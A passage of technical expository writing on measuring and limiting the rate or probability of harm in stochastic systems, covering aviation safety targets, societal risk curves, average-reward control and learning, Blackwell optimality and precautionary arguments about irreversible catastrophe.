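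These figures are averages. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that the engineer averages the probability of failure over all the flights in an aircraft's life, or over a full cycle of inspections, and divides by the average flight length. Some flights can therefore be riskier than the average. Suppose a main pump fails 10⁻⁷ times per hour and its backup fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, but a failed backup is only noticed at inspections 1,000 hours apart. Just before an inspection, there is about a 1% chance that the backup has failed, so the risk of losing both pumps is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, twice the average over the whole interval.

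The result can also depend on flight length. MathPages compares two systems that both just meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour on ten-hour flights. One system's risk grows in proportion to flight length, while the other's is the same for every flight, as it might be for landing gear. On two-hour flights, the first system still meets the limit. The second system makes five times as many flights in the same number of hours, so its rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ and exceeds the limit, although each flight is as safe as before.

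### Societal risk curves

A single limit on the rate of harm treats all harms alike. Aviation requirements instead set a separate limit for each severity. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general form, the societal risk curve, which gives the permitted yearly frequency of adverse events of each magnitude. They argue that quantitative safety assessments would let society demand a definite level of safety from AI developers, and that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. They cite bridge building as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

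One can write such a curve as a function F(m), the permitted number of events per year that harm at least m people. For a Markov chain, this becomes a separate limit on the rate of entry into harm for each m. Adding up F(m) over all m from 1 upward gives the average number of people harmed per year that the curve allows. If F(m) is 0.1/m and the largest possible event harms a million people, the total is about 1.4 people a year, and it keeps growing if even larger events are possible. If F(m) is 0.1/m², the total stays below 0.17 however large the events can be. The total therefore depends on the curve's slope as well as its starting point. A frequency per year is hard to interpret for events so large that they could happen only once.

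The example specification in Nora Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme limits the probability of a harmful outcome, not its frequency. If the developers add a period of one year, the probability of at least one harmful outcome in that year is never more than the expected number, and for rare events the two are nearly equal.

A societal limit covers all systems together, so a regulator has to divide it among them. Suppose society accepts one event of a certain size per thousand years, and a thousand AI systems could each cause one. An equal division allows each system 10⁻⁶ events per year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour of continuous operation. This is almost ten times as strict as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures.

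## Average reward as an objective for control and learning

We can use a limit on the rate of harm to accept or reject a finished design, but an operator also has to decide how to run the system. If we assign a reward to each step, a controller can maximise the long-run average reward. The reward can represent useful work, the absence of harm or both.

### Gain and bias

Suppose the operator of the server with one-step outages can choose between two modes in Normal. Fast mode earns 1 per step and leads to Degraded with probability 0.01, as before. Slow mode earns 0.8 per step and leads to Degraded with probability 0.001. The server earns nothing in Degraded or Harm.

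The gain g of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. A server that always runs fast spends 9000/9101 of its time in Normal, so its gain is about 0.989. One that always runs slow spends 90,000/90,101 of its time there and earns 0.8 for each of those steps, so its gain is about 0.799.

The bias h(s) is the total reward gained or lost, relative to the gain, before the process settles. It measures how much the starting state matters. For a fixed policy, gain and bias satisfy

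g + h(s) = r(s) + Σₜ p(s, t) · h(t),

where r(s) is the reward for a step in state s. These equations determine only the differences between biases, so we can set h(Normal) to 0. In fast mode, h(Degraded) is then −1.11 and h(Harm) is −0.99. On average, a server that starts in Degraded ends up 1.11 units of work behind one that starts in Normal, and it never catches up.

To find the best policy, we take the best action in each state:

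g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₜ pₐ(s, t) · h(t) ].

This is the average-reward optimality equation. With the biases above, fast mode gives 1 − 0.01 × 1.11 = 0.989 in Normal, and slow mode gives 0.8 − 0.001 × 1.11 = 0.799. Fast mode is better, so a controller that maximises work alone will always use it.

One equation per state is enough here because the chain has a single closed group under every policy, so the gain is the same from every starting state. If there can be several closed groups, the gain may depend on where the system starts. Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, give the pair of equations for this case:

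g(s) = maxₐ Σₜ pₐ(s, t) · g(t)

g(s) + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₜ pₐ(s, t) · h(t) ].

The top equation concerns which closed group the system ends up in, and the bottom one concerns the reward it collects along the way. A policy is optimal if its action in every state attains both maxima.

The server whose operator retires some degraded machines is an example, if we also make outages permanent and give a reward of 1 for every step outside Harm. The gain is then 1 in Retired, 0 in Harm and 0.9 in both Normal and Degraded. In Degraded, the top equation is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9.

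### Maximising work under a limit on harm

There is another way to find the best policy, which makes it easy to add a limit on harm. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps in which the system is in state s and the controller picks action a. We choose these shares to

maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(t, a) = Σₛ,ₐ pₐ(s, t) · x(s, a) for every state t,

with all shares nonnegative and adding up to one. The constraint for state t requires the system to enter t as often as it leaves. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is very large. The policy follows from the solution: in state s, pick action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of s. For several closed groups, Ávila and Junca's version of the program has a second set of variables, which track how the system gets from its starting state to each group.

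Now suppose harm may occur at most once per 20,000 steps on average. Write F and S for the shares of fast and slow steps, D for the share of Degraded and H for the share of Harm. The constraints are

0.9 · D = 0.01 · F + 0.001 · S

H = 0.01 · D

F + S + D + H = 1

H ≤ 0.00005.

Fast mode earns more and causes more harm, so the best policy uses the whole allowance. Setting H to 0.00005 gives D = 0.005, and the remaining equations give F = 0.389 and S = 0.606. The server runs fast in about 39% of its Normal steps and earns F + 0.8 · S, or about 0.874, per step.

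| Policy in Normal | Reward per step | Average steps between outages |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.799 | 90,101 |
| Fast in 39% of steps, chosen at random | 0.874 | 20,000 |
| Always fast | 0.989 | 9,101 |

A policy that depends only on the current state must randomise to achieve this. Without randomness, its only options are the top and bottom rows of the table. Always running fast breaks the limit, and always running slow leaves more than three quarters of the allowance unused.

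The general reason is that a linear program with m independent equations has an optimal solution in which at most m variables are nonzero. Without the limit on harm, the server's program has three independent equations, and each of the three states needs at least one nonzero share, so this solution uses exactly one action in each state. The limit acts as a fourth equation and allows one more nonzero share, and so a second action in one state. With a single closed group, each further limit requires randomising in at most one more state.

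Penalizing each outage instead of limiting the outage rate would not lead to this policy. If the penalty is about 1,921 units of reward, fast and slow mode are equally good. With a smaller penalty the best policy is always fast, and with a larger one it is always slow. At the exact point where the modes tie, every mixture of them is equally good, so the penalty gives no reason to choose 39%. A controller trained with a fixed penalty for each outage will therefore probably settle on one mode, and there may be no penalty that gives the intended outage rate.

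How the operator mixes the two modes also matters. If 39.4% of servers ran fast forever and the rest ran slow forever, the averages over all servers would be the same, but, as with the randomly installed servers, some would break the limit, because every fast server would have outages at more than twice the permitted rate. Randomising at each step keeps every server at the limit almost surely. A fixed schedule, such as fast mode in 39 of every 100 Normal steps, also works, but it requires the controller to count steps.

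A limit on the probability of ever causing harm leads to different behaviour from a limit on the rate of harm. Ávila and Junca maximise the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of ever entering a forbidden set below a bound. They show that the best policy may need to remember whether the system has already entered that set, so they add a yes-or-no flag to the state to record this. In their five-state example, one route to the goal passes through the forbidden set. A run that has not yet entered the set may take this route at most half the time, but a run that has can take it every time, because further visits no longer count. This is unattractive in a safety requirement because the controller has no reason to avoid further harm after the first, whereas a limit on the rate counts every entry into harm.

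### Two reductions with the same name

Researchers reduce safety to average reward in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, change the model so that the system can never leave a harm state, and give a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state. A run that never enters a harm state has an average reward of 1, while a run that enters one, whether after ten steps or ten million, gets no reward from then on, so its average tends to 0. The expected average reward, called the gain, is therefore the probability of never entering a harm state.

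Let g*(s) be the largest gain that any policy achieves from state s. They prove that some policy keeps the system safe forever with probability at least α, starting from s, if and only if α ≤ g*(s).

Ávila and Junca had already proved the main step, which is that if a system can't leave a set once it has entered, its long-run share of time in the set equals the probability that it ever gets there. This is because the probability of being in the set at step t rises towards the probability of ever reaching it, and the average of a convergent sequence has the same limit as the sequence. Making harm permanent turns the harm states into such a set, so the long-run share of time outside them is the probability of never reaching them. Omidi and colleagues are right that their objective differs from the reach-avoid problems in the earlier paper, but their theorem follows from that paper in one line.

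They compute g* with a linear program that replaces each maximum in the pair of optimality equations by inequalities:

minimise Σₛ w(s) · g(s)

subject to g(s) ≥ Σₜ pₐ(s, t) · g(t)

and g(s) + h(s) ≥ r(s) + Σₜ pₐ(s, t) · h(t), for every state s and action a,

where the weights w(s) can be any positive numbers that add up to one. A single solution gives g* for every state. It therefore shows which states are safe with probability 1, which with probability at least 0.9, and so on for any other level. Solving the dual program, which has the long-run shares as variables, gives the policy.

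Omidi and colleagues test this on two standard control problems, both with time steps of 0.1. In the double integrator, a controller pushes an object along a line with a force of up to 2 in either direction. The object's position must stay between 0 and 4, and its speed must not exceed 3. The disturbance is drawn from a standard normal distribution, with any value beyond ±1 replaced by ±1. In the inverted pendulum, the angle must stay within 0.3 of upright and the angular velocity within 0.6, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.75. They use a grid of 161 × 161 states for the double integrator and 201 × 201 for the pendulum, and allow 81 actions. The double integrator therefore has about 2.1 million state-action pairs. To estimate the transition probabilities, they simulate each pair 100 times and round each result to the nearest grid point.

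For both systems, the set of states that are safe with probability 1 matched the set that an earlier method finds without discounting. Discounting helps that method converge, but its safe set then depends on the discount factor. Lowering the required probability from 1 to about 0.4 nearly doubled the set of acceptable states for the pendulum, while relaxing it for the double integrator enlarged the set only slightly. The linear program's running time increased much more slowly with the number of states than the discounted method's. But the discounted method used a different algorithm, value iteration, so this comparison does not show that average reward is the easier objective.

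The guarantees hold for the grid, but not necessarily for the physical system. On the double integrator's grid, neighbouring positions are 0.0375 apart. An object with a speed of 0.125 should move 0.0125 in one step, but the nearest grid point is the one it started from, so its position in the model doesn't change. An object that drifts slowly towards the edge of the safe region can therefore look stationary. Even tiny errors like this can matter. In Tkachev and Abate's example, a tiny error at each step changed the probability of staying safe forever from one to zero.

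This gain is the probability of staying safe forever, so it is zero everywhere if no policy gives the system a closed safe set. Both test systems have such a set because their disturbances are bounded and the controller can overcome them, but the two-mode server does not.

If the server can recover from outages and earns 1 for every step outside Harm, the gain is instead the share of time without an outage. The next table compares the two gains.

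| Policy | Gain if harm is permanent | Gain if harm lasts one step |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 9,100/9,101 |
| Fast in 39% of Normal steps | 0 | 19,999/20,000 |
| Always slow | 0 | 90,100/90,101 |
| Always fast, some degraded machines retired | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the right-hand column is a rate, and a controller has a reason to prefer slow mode to fast mode only in that column. In the last row, outages before retirement lower the gain to 0.9 when harm is permanent but have no effect on the long-run average when it is not, so the rate is not simply a more sensitive version of the same measure.

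Falah, Guha and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP*, make a similar distinction with an example about exploring Mars. A direct route to the interesting zones carries a small risk of falling into a crevasse, while a slower route carries none. With a single rover, the objective should be to maximise the probability of avoiding the crevasse forever while returning to the interesting zones again and again, so the rover should never take the direct route, however small the risk. With a fleet of drones, losing a few is acceptable and the objective should be to maximise the expected time in the interesting zones, so the drones should take the direct route.

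### Learning the best policy from experience

The linear programs require known transition probabilities. Without them, a controller can learn from experience, but most reinforcement learning maximises a discounted total. This total multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one.

Discounting can make a controller choose late harm over early harm even when the late harm is far more likely. In the earlier example, repairing a fault causes an immediate outage with probability 0.01, while patching it causes one with probability 0.5 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, an outage 100 steps ahead counts about 0.6% as much as an immediate one. The discounted risk is therefore about 0.003 for the patch and 0.01 for the repair, so the controller patches every fault. It has an outage about every 400 steps, compared with about every 10,000 for a controller that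 repairs.

A γ closer to one would correct this. But Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that the value needed depends on the system's unknown dynamics, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches one. They use differential Q-learning, which maximises the average reward directly. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a) and a running estimate ĝ of the gain. After the controller takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state t, the algorithm computes

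δ = r − ĝ + maxᵦ Q(t, b) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions b available in t. It then adds a small multiple of δ to Q(s, a) and a smaller or larger multiple of δ to ĝ. If the optimality equation holds, δ is zero on average, so the updates push the table towards a solution of that equation.

The estimate ĝ converges to the best possible gain under five conditions. The MDP must be communicating, meaning that the controller can get from any state to any other under some policy. The solution to the optimality equation must be unique up to an added constant. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The learner must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and it must not update some pairs infinitely more often than others.

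### Requirements on infinite behaviour

Kazemi and colleagues use this algorithm to learn policies that meet logical requirements on endless runs. Their method covers absolute liveness properties, a subclass of the omega-regular properties. Omega-regular properties are the properties of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check, and they include everything that linear temporal logic can express. A run with an absolute liveness property keeps it when we add any finite sequence of events to the beginning, so a learner's early mistakes don't rule out success.

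"Harm never occurs" is not an absolute liveness property, because adding one harm to the beginning of a harmless run makes it false. "Harm occurs only finitely often" is one, because a finite beginning can add only finitely many harms. "The server returns to Normal infinitely often" is also one. Putting "eventually" in front of any property that some run can satisfy makes it an absolute liveness property. For example, "harm never occurs" becomes "eventually, harm never occurs again", which is a much weaker requirement.

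The method translates a property into rewards with a reward machine, a small automaton that follows the run and gives rewards that can depend on past events. Some of the automaton's transitions are "accepting", and a run has the property if it can make the automaton take these transitions infinitely often. For "harm occurs only finitely often", the automaton has two states. The controller starts in a waiting state and chooses when to declare that no more harm will occur. After the declaration, each harmless step is an accepting transition and gives a reward of 1. If harm does occur, the controller has to reset the automaton to the waiting state and receives a penalty. The reset changes only the automaton, not the server.

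Resets are necessary because the learning algorithm needs a communicating MDP, and combining a communicating MDP with an automaton can produce one that is not communicating. Kazemi and colleagues give the example "a eventually holds forever, or a eventually fails forever". Without resets, a controller that has declared one outcome can never try the other.

The penalty has to be large enough that a controller gains nothing by resetting forever. Otherwise, it could repeatedly declare that harm is over, collect rewards until the next harm, and reset. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always exists. They also prove that, with such a penalty, every policy that depends only on the states of the system and the automaton and maximises the average reward also maximises the probability that the property holds. Their bound on the penalty is one divided by the lowest long-run frequency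 of resets among policies that depend only on these states and reset forever.

For the server with two modes, that bound is about 90,000, because the controller could collect about that much reward between outages in slow mode. Safer systems need larger penalties, so a learner that does not know how rare harm is cannot work out the right value in advance. The penalties in the main experiments ranged from 1 to 150.

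Even with the right penalty, this method does not help choose between the server's two modes. Kazemi and colleagues prove that in a communicating MDP, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. For "harm occurs only finitely often", it is 0 because outages continue forever in both modes. The best average reward is also 0, and the controller can achieve it in either mode by never declaring that harm is over. With a much smaller penalty, slow mode would earn more because it needs fewer resets, but the reward would then measure the rate of harm rather than the probability that harm stops.

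The property is more useful if some policy can avoid harm altogether. Suppose the server also has an idle mode, which earns nothing and never leads to Degraded. A controller that eventually idles forever satisfies the property with probability one, however many outages it caused while learning, but its average reward for its work is zero. Every other policy that satisfies the property has the same average, because using fast or slow mode infinitely often would almost surely cause infinitely many outages. A limit of one outage per 20,000 steps instead allows an average of 0.874.

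Kazemi and colleagues also consider maximising average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy a property. In one example, a controller has to visit state A infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 per step only in state B. It can satisfy the requirement and still earn the maximum average of 1 by staying in B for longer and longer between visits to A. If A were a safety inspection, the inspections would continue forever but become arbitrarily rare.

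Their learning method avoids unlimited memory by setting how often the controller is pushed to make an accepting transition. At each step, the method switches on a flag with a small probability β, and the controller then receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition. A smaller β brings the average reward closer to the best possible value. In the two-state example, the learned policy achieved an average reward of 0.999.

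The experiments on properties without an additional reward compared the method with two earlier methods based on discounting, on ten problems with between 4 and 2,592 states. Each method was trained in a single run, without ever returning the system to its starting state. Because the earlier methods might have no suitable settings, the experiments sampled 200 combinations of settings for each method and problem, and each combination was trained for 10 million steps. On every problem, some combinations led the new method to a policy that satisfied the property with probability one, whereas on many problems no combination worked for the earlier methods.

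The new method's main advantage is that it doesn't need restarts. When the researchers let the earlier methods restart and tuned all settings by hand, neither the new method nor the earlier ones consistently trained faster. On a small grid with slippery ice, the new method took 1 second and the earlier ones took 10 and 20 seconds. On a problem with 1,296 states, the new method took 16 seconds and the earlier ones took about 3.

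### What the learning guarantees cover

Kazemi and colleagues' convergence result holds in the limit and gives no bound on the number of steps needed. Finite-time results do exist for ordinary average reward in a communicating MDP. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe algorithms, such as UCRL2, that learn from a single run without restarts. The regret of these algorithms, which is their total shortfall relative to the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps.

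Logical requirements are harder. Earlier researchers proved that an algorithm that knows nothing about the transition probabilities cannot learn a nearly optimal policy for every requirement in linear temporal logic with high confidence from a limited number of samples. The difficulty is again that no fixed number of samples can rule out a very rare transition. A known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities removes this obstacle, because after enough attempts the learner can conclude that a transition it has never seen is probably impossible.

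Majumdar and colleagues assume such a bound. Their algorithm learns in episodes that all start from the same state. Each episode ends when the system reaches a goal or a forbidden state, or at a deadline if it reaches neither. After K episodes, the total shortfall in the probability of success is of order √K, so the average shortfall per episode is of order 1/√K. Reducing that average tenfold takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

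Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do not need a known bound because their algorithm guesses one. The algorithm maximises the probability of reaching a goal, the core problem for all omega-regular properties. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, and it aims for a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The assumption is correct from some stage onwards. The tolerance eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is then optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and every policy after some finite stage is optimal. This guarantee is stronger than convergence in the limit or a bound on regret, which allows poor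 policies to keep appearing as long as they become rare.

The learner cannot determine when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between policies, but it is extremely small. For a model with three states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.001, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², and the tolerance does not fall below that until stage 138. Learning was much faster in experiments on nine benchmark problems, where the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one of these, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the probability of success only began to converge around stage 16, so it found a good policy long before the bounds could confirm that the policy was good.

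*Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi and Soudjani, 2020) also turns logical requirements into average rewards. It shows by example that a convergence guarantee for finite models can fail when states are continuous. Under an additional assumption about the system, the best average reward does converge to the best probability of satisfying the requirement.

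None of these results limits the harm a learner causes while it learns. Differential Q-learning has to keep trying every action. Suppose a learner has correctly settled on slow mode for the server but still picks a mode at random in 10% of Normal steps, a typical amount of exploration. It then runs fast in 5% of those steps and has an outage about every 62,000 steps, instead of every 90,000. The algorithms of Majumdar and colleagues and of Palasamudram and colleagues rely on restarting the system after a failure, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a deployed system whose failures are permanent.

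## Harm that cannot be undone

A system cannot restart after a permanent failure, and long-run averages become useless for comparing designs. Suppose the server with a fast and a slow mode never recovers from an outage. In either mode it almost surely ends up in Harm and stays there, so its long-run share of time in harm is 1, the worst possible score. It can enter Harm only once, so its long-run number of entries into harm per step is 0, the best possible score. The modes tie on both measures, even though the server lasts 9,100 steps on average in fast mode and 90,100 in slow mode.

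### Measures that still rank the two modes

Mean time to harm is the simplest measure that separates the modes. Another is the hazard of a server that has already survived for a long time. The probability that such a server is in Degraded settles at a fixed value, so its hazard settles too, even though the server will eventually fail. The settled probabilities form a quasi-stationary distribution. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025), Bartlett introduced this term after noting that some processes bound to end can last long enough for their long-run behaviour to matter.

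*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) gives the standard equations. A quasi-stationary distribution μ satisfies

Σₛ μ(s) · p(s, t) = λ · μ(t) for every safe state t,

where the sum covers only the safe states. A system that starts with distribution μ survives n steps with probability λⁿ, so its hazard is 1 − λ at every step. In fast mode, λ is the larger solution of λ² − 1.09λ + 0.0901 = 0, which is about 0.99989, and the settled hazard is 1.099 × 10⁻⁴. This is very close to 1/9,100 because the starting state stops mattering within a few steps.

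We can also ask how likely harm is before a random end time. Suppose the period of interest continues from each step to the next with probability γ. A first harm at step τ then falls within the period with probability γ^τ, so

Pr(harm before the end) = E[γ^τ].

The probability of harm before a random end time equals the expected discounted penalty when the first harm incurs a penalty of 1. A controller that minimises this discounted penalty therefore minimises that probability. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the period lasts about 1,000 steps on average.

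| Measure, starting in Normal | Fast mode | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in harm | 1 | 1 |
| Mean time to harm | 9,100 steps | 90,100 steps |
| Settled hazard per step | 1.099 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.110 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Harm before a random end, about 1,000 steps on average | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| The same, about 100,000 steps on average | 0.917 | 0.526 |
| The same, about 10 million steps on average | 0.999 | 0.991 |

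These measures are consistent for the server but can conflict for other systems. For example, a system might fail at its first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise have a constant hazard of one in a million. Its mean time to harm is about 100,000 steps and its settled hazard is 10⁻⁶, both better than slow mode's. The few such systems that survive the first step last long enough to raise the mean, and the settled hazard describes only those survivors. The probability of harm over a random period of about 1,000 steps is about 0.9, against 0.011 for slow mode.

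In some systems, almost every run enters harm before the hazard settles. *On quantitative convergence to quasi-stationarity* (2014) studies a walk on the levels 0 to N that moves up or down with equal probability, with harm at 0. At the top level it stays put instead of moving up. For N = 1,000 the settled hazard is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per step, but a walk that starts at level 1 has a one-half probability of entering harm on its first step. The paper estimates that it takes about N² ln N steps to reach the settled pattern, or roughly seven million here. By then, fewer than one walk in a thousand has avoided harm, even among those that start at the top.

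A system may not have a single settled hazard. *Domains of attraction of quasi-stationary distributions for an absorbed random walk* (2026) considers a queue of unlimited length that tends to shrink, stopped when it first empties. This process has a family of quasi-stationary distributions with different decay rates, and the starting distribution determines which one it approaches. A finite chain whose safe states cannot all reach one another can have a similar problem. For example, suppose outages are permanent for the randomly installed servers from the section on long-run rates. Their average hazard is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ soon after installation and falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ as the badly installed ones fail, although no individual server becomes safer.

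Discounting does count early harm, but the answer depends on γ. The two modes look very different over 1,000 steps and almost the same over ten million. In economic models, γ usually reflects a preference for earlier benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the tradeoff between faster growth from transformative AI and the extinction risk that comes with it. A higher rate of time preference gives less weight to both future extinction and the benefits of growth, so it can make accepting the risk more or less attractive.

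### Early harm and Blackwell optimality

A finite amount of early harm does not change a long-run average, even if every harm is repairable, as the example of a century of failures in the section on long-run rates showed. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe gain, the long-run average reward, as "often too asymptotic".

One fix is to use bias to break ties. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents a learning algorithm that first maximises the gain and then maximises the bias among policies with the best gain. If each harm reduces the reward by 1, a million early harms lower the bias by about a million, so this rule excludes a policy that causes them whenever another policy has the same gain without them.

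The same rule restores the ranking of the server's modes when outages are permanent. With a reward of 1 for every step outside Harm, both modes have a gain of 0, and the bias from Normal is the expected number of steps before harm, which is 9,100 in fast mode and 90,100 in slow mode. Omidi and colleagues use the same reward but judge safety by gain alone. If the reward is for work instead, the server completes an average of 9,000 units before it fails in fast mode and 72,000 in slow mode. A controller that maximises gain and then bias would therefore choose slow mode, although it chose fast mode with the same reward for work when outages lasted one step.

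However, bias only breaks ties between policies with equal gain. Suppose policy A causes a million harms at the start but has a long-run harm rate lower than policy B's by 10⁻¹². A has the better gain, so it ranks first. The lower rate takes 10¹⁸ steps to make up for the early harms, which at one step per second is more than twice the age of the universe.

Policies can also tie on both gain and bias, for example if they cause the same number of early harms at different times. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes an infinite series of tie-breaks that starts with gain and bias, and a policy that is optimal at every level is called Blackwell optimal. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an equivalent definition, that the policy is best for every discount factor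 above some threshold below one. In 1962, David Blackwell proposed looking for such policies, and in 1969 Veinott showed that only finitely many of the tie-breaks matter in a finite model.

For the server with permanent outages and a reward for work, the threshold discount factor is about 0.9996. A controller with a lower discount factor runs fast, because it gives too little weight to what happens after the first 2,500 steps or so. Slow mode is Blackwell optimal because the controller chooses it at every discount factor above the threshold.

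This threshold is very sensitive to rare transitions. If we cut the probability of going from Degraded to Harm from 0.01 to one in a billion, slow mode remains Blackwell optimal, but it beats fast mode only for discount factors that give substantial weight to the next 25 billion steps, or nearly 800 years at one step per second. If we cut that probability to zero, fast mode is best for every discount factor. Boone and Tuynman note that this kind of threshold is a discontinuous function of the model, which makes it hard to use when the model is estimated from noisy data. Like the probability of eventual harm, Blackwell optimality can depend on whether a transition is possible, however unlikely.

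A learner may also be unable to confirm that a policy is Blackwell optimal. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two policies. The first has a long-run average reward of 2 and a good immediate reward, and the second has an average of 2 + θ and a worse immediate reward. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better because of its immediate reward, but no finite amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero. Their algorithm treats policies with nearly equal estimated gains as tied and reduces the tolerance as data accumulate. Its probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero, but they prove that a learner can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias.

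They also assume that the controller can get from any state to any other under some policy, which is impossible when harm is permanent. Their algorithm collects data by picking actions uniformly at random. A server run this way would probably fail permanently long before the algorithm settled on slow mode.

### Equal averages, different patterns

Suppose one system has a bad step at random, on average once every 10,000 steps, and another has a single outage of 1,000 steps in every ten million. Both are bad 0.01% of the time. At one step per second, the first has a one-second fault about every three hours, and the second fails for 17 minutes about every four months. A patient on a ventilator would probably not notice the one-second faults but might die during a 17-minute outage. For a railway signal that might wrongly show green, the single long outage could be safer, because staff can stop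 the trains once they notice it.

In a window of a million steps, the first system nearly always has between 70 and 130 bad steps. The second has none in about nine windows out of ten and usually 1,000 in the others. Bias and Blackwell optimality do not distinguish the two systems. If we start observing each system at a random time in a long run, the probability of a bad step is 1 in 10,000 at every later step for both, so their expected discounted costs are equal for every discount factor. To distinguish them, we need a cost that depends on the length of an outage, or a separate limit on long outages.

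Regulators set separate limits for harm to many people at once. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. It also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Suppose a site exposes 500 residents to the individual limit, so that it kills one resident every 20 years on average. The site is within both limits if the deaths happen one at a time. If they happen only in accidents that kill 50 at once, each resident's risk is the same, but the accidents happen once in 1,000 years on average, five times as often as the second limit allows.

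### Rates for losses that recur

Whether harm is permanent depends on what we count as the system. If the operator replaces each dead server with a new one at the next step, the outage is permanent for that server, but the installation behaves exactly like the repairable server and loses one machine every 9,101 steps on average. A rate is then meaningful again, as it was for Falah and colleagues' fleet of Mars drones but not for their single rover.

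The main defence of rates is that most of the harm regulators deal with recurs. A crash is final for the aircraft and everyone aboard, but the airlines keep flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines the average probability of a failure per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flying hours. Both numbers are finite, so the rate involves no limit as time goes to infinity and does not ignore early failures.

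*14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) also in effect limits total probability, because it defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. If a type flies 300 million hours in total, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is expected to occur 0.3 times and has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once. Besides limiting rates, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to show that such a failure would not be catastrophic.

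Defenders of rates can also point out that societies already accept them openly. HSE based its criterion for large accidents on the industrial installations at Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams. Nothing in that process suggests that the same reasoning applies to an accident that would leave no society to review the limit.

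### Total risk for catastrophes

Critics of rates are concerned with accidents that cannot be undone. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that is local and recoverable. They reject it for "ruin", a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as the extinction of humanity. They argue that anyone who finds a small risk of ruin reasonable once should find it reasonable again, and that repeated small risks eventually lead to ruin with probability one. They also argue that harm lasting forever is infinite, so any positive probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

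Their first argument is correct if the risk stays constant, but not if it shrinks fast enough for its sum to be finite. The second gives no reason to prefer slow mode to fast mode if every option, including doing nothing, carries some probability of ruin, because every option then has infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived more than three billion years of natural variation. That seems sensible, but it means the size of the probability matters after all.

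The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more usable proposal in *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes at length. Ord is concerned with existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and wants a strict "risk budget over our entire future". A constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the probability of surviving every century would be

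(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.009)(1 − 0.0081) ⋯ ≈ 0.9046.

The post replies that the risk does not have to keep falling if the future is finite. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1%. This is right, but it requires a very low annual risk. A comment on *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year leaves about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of surviving a million years.

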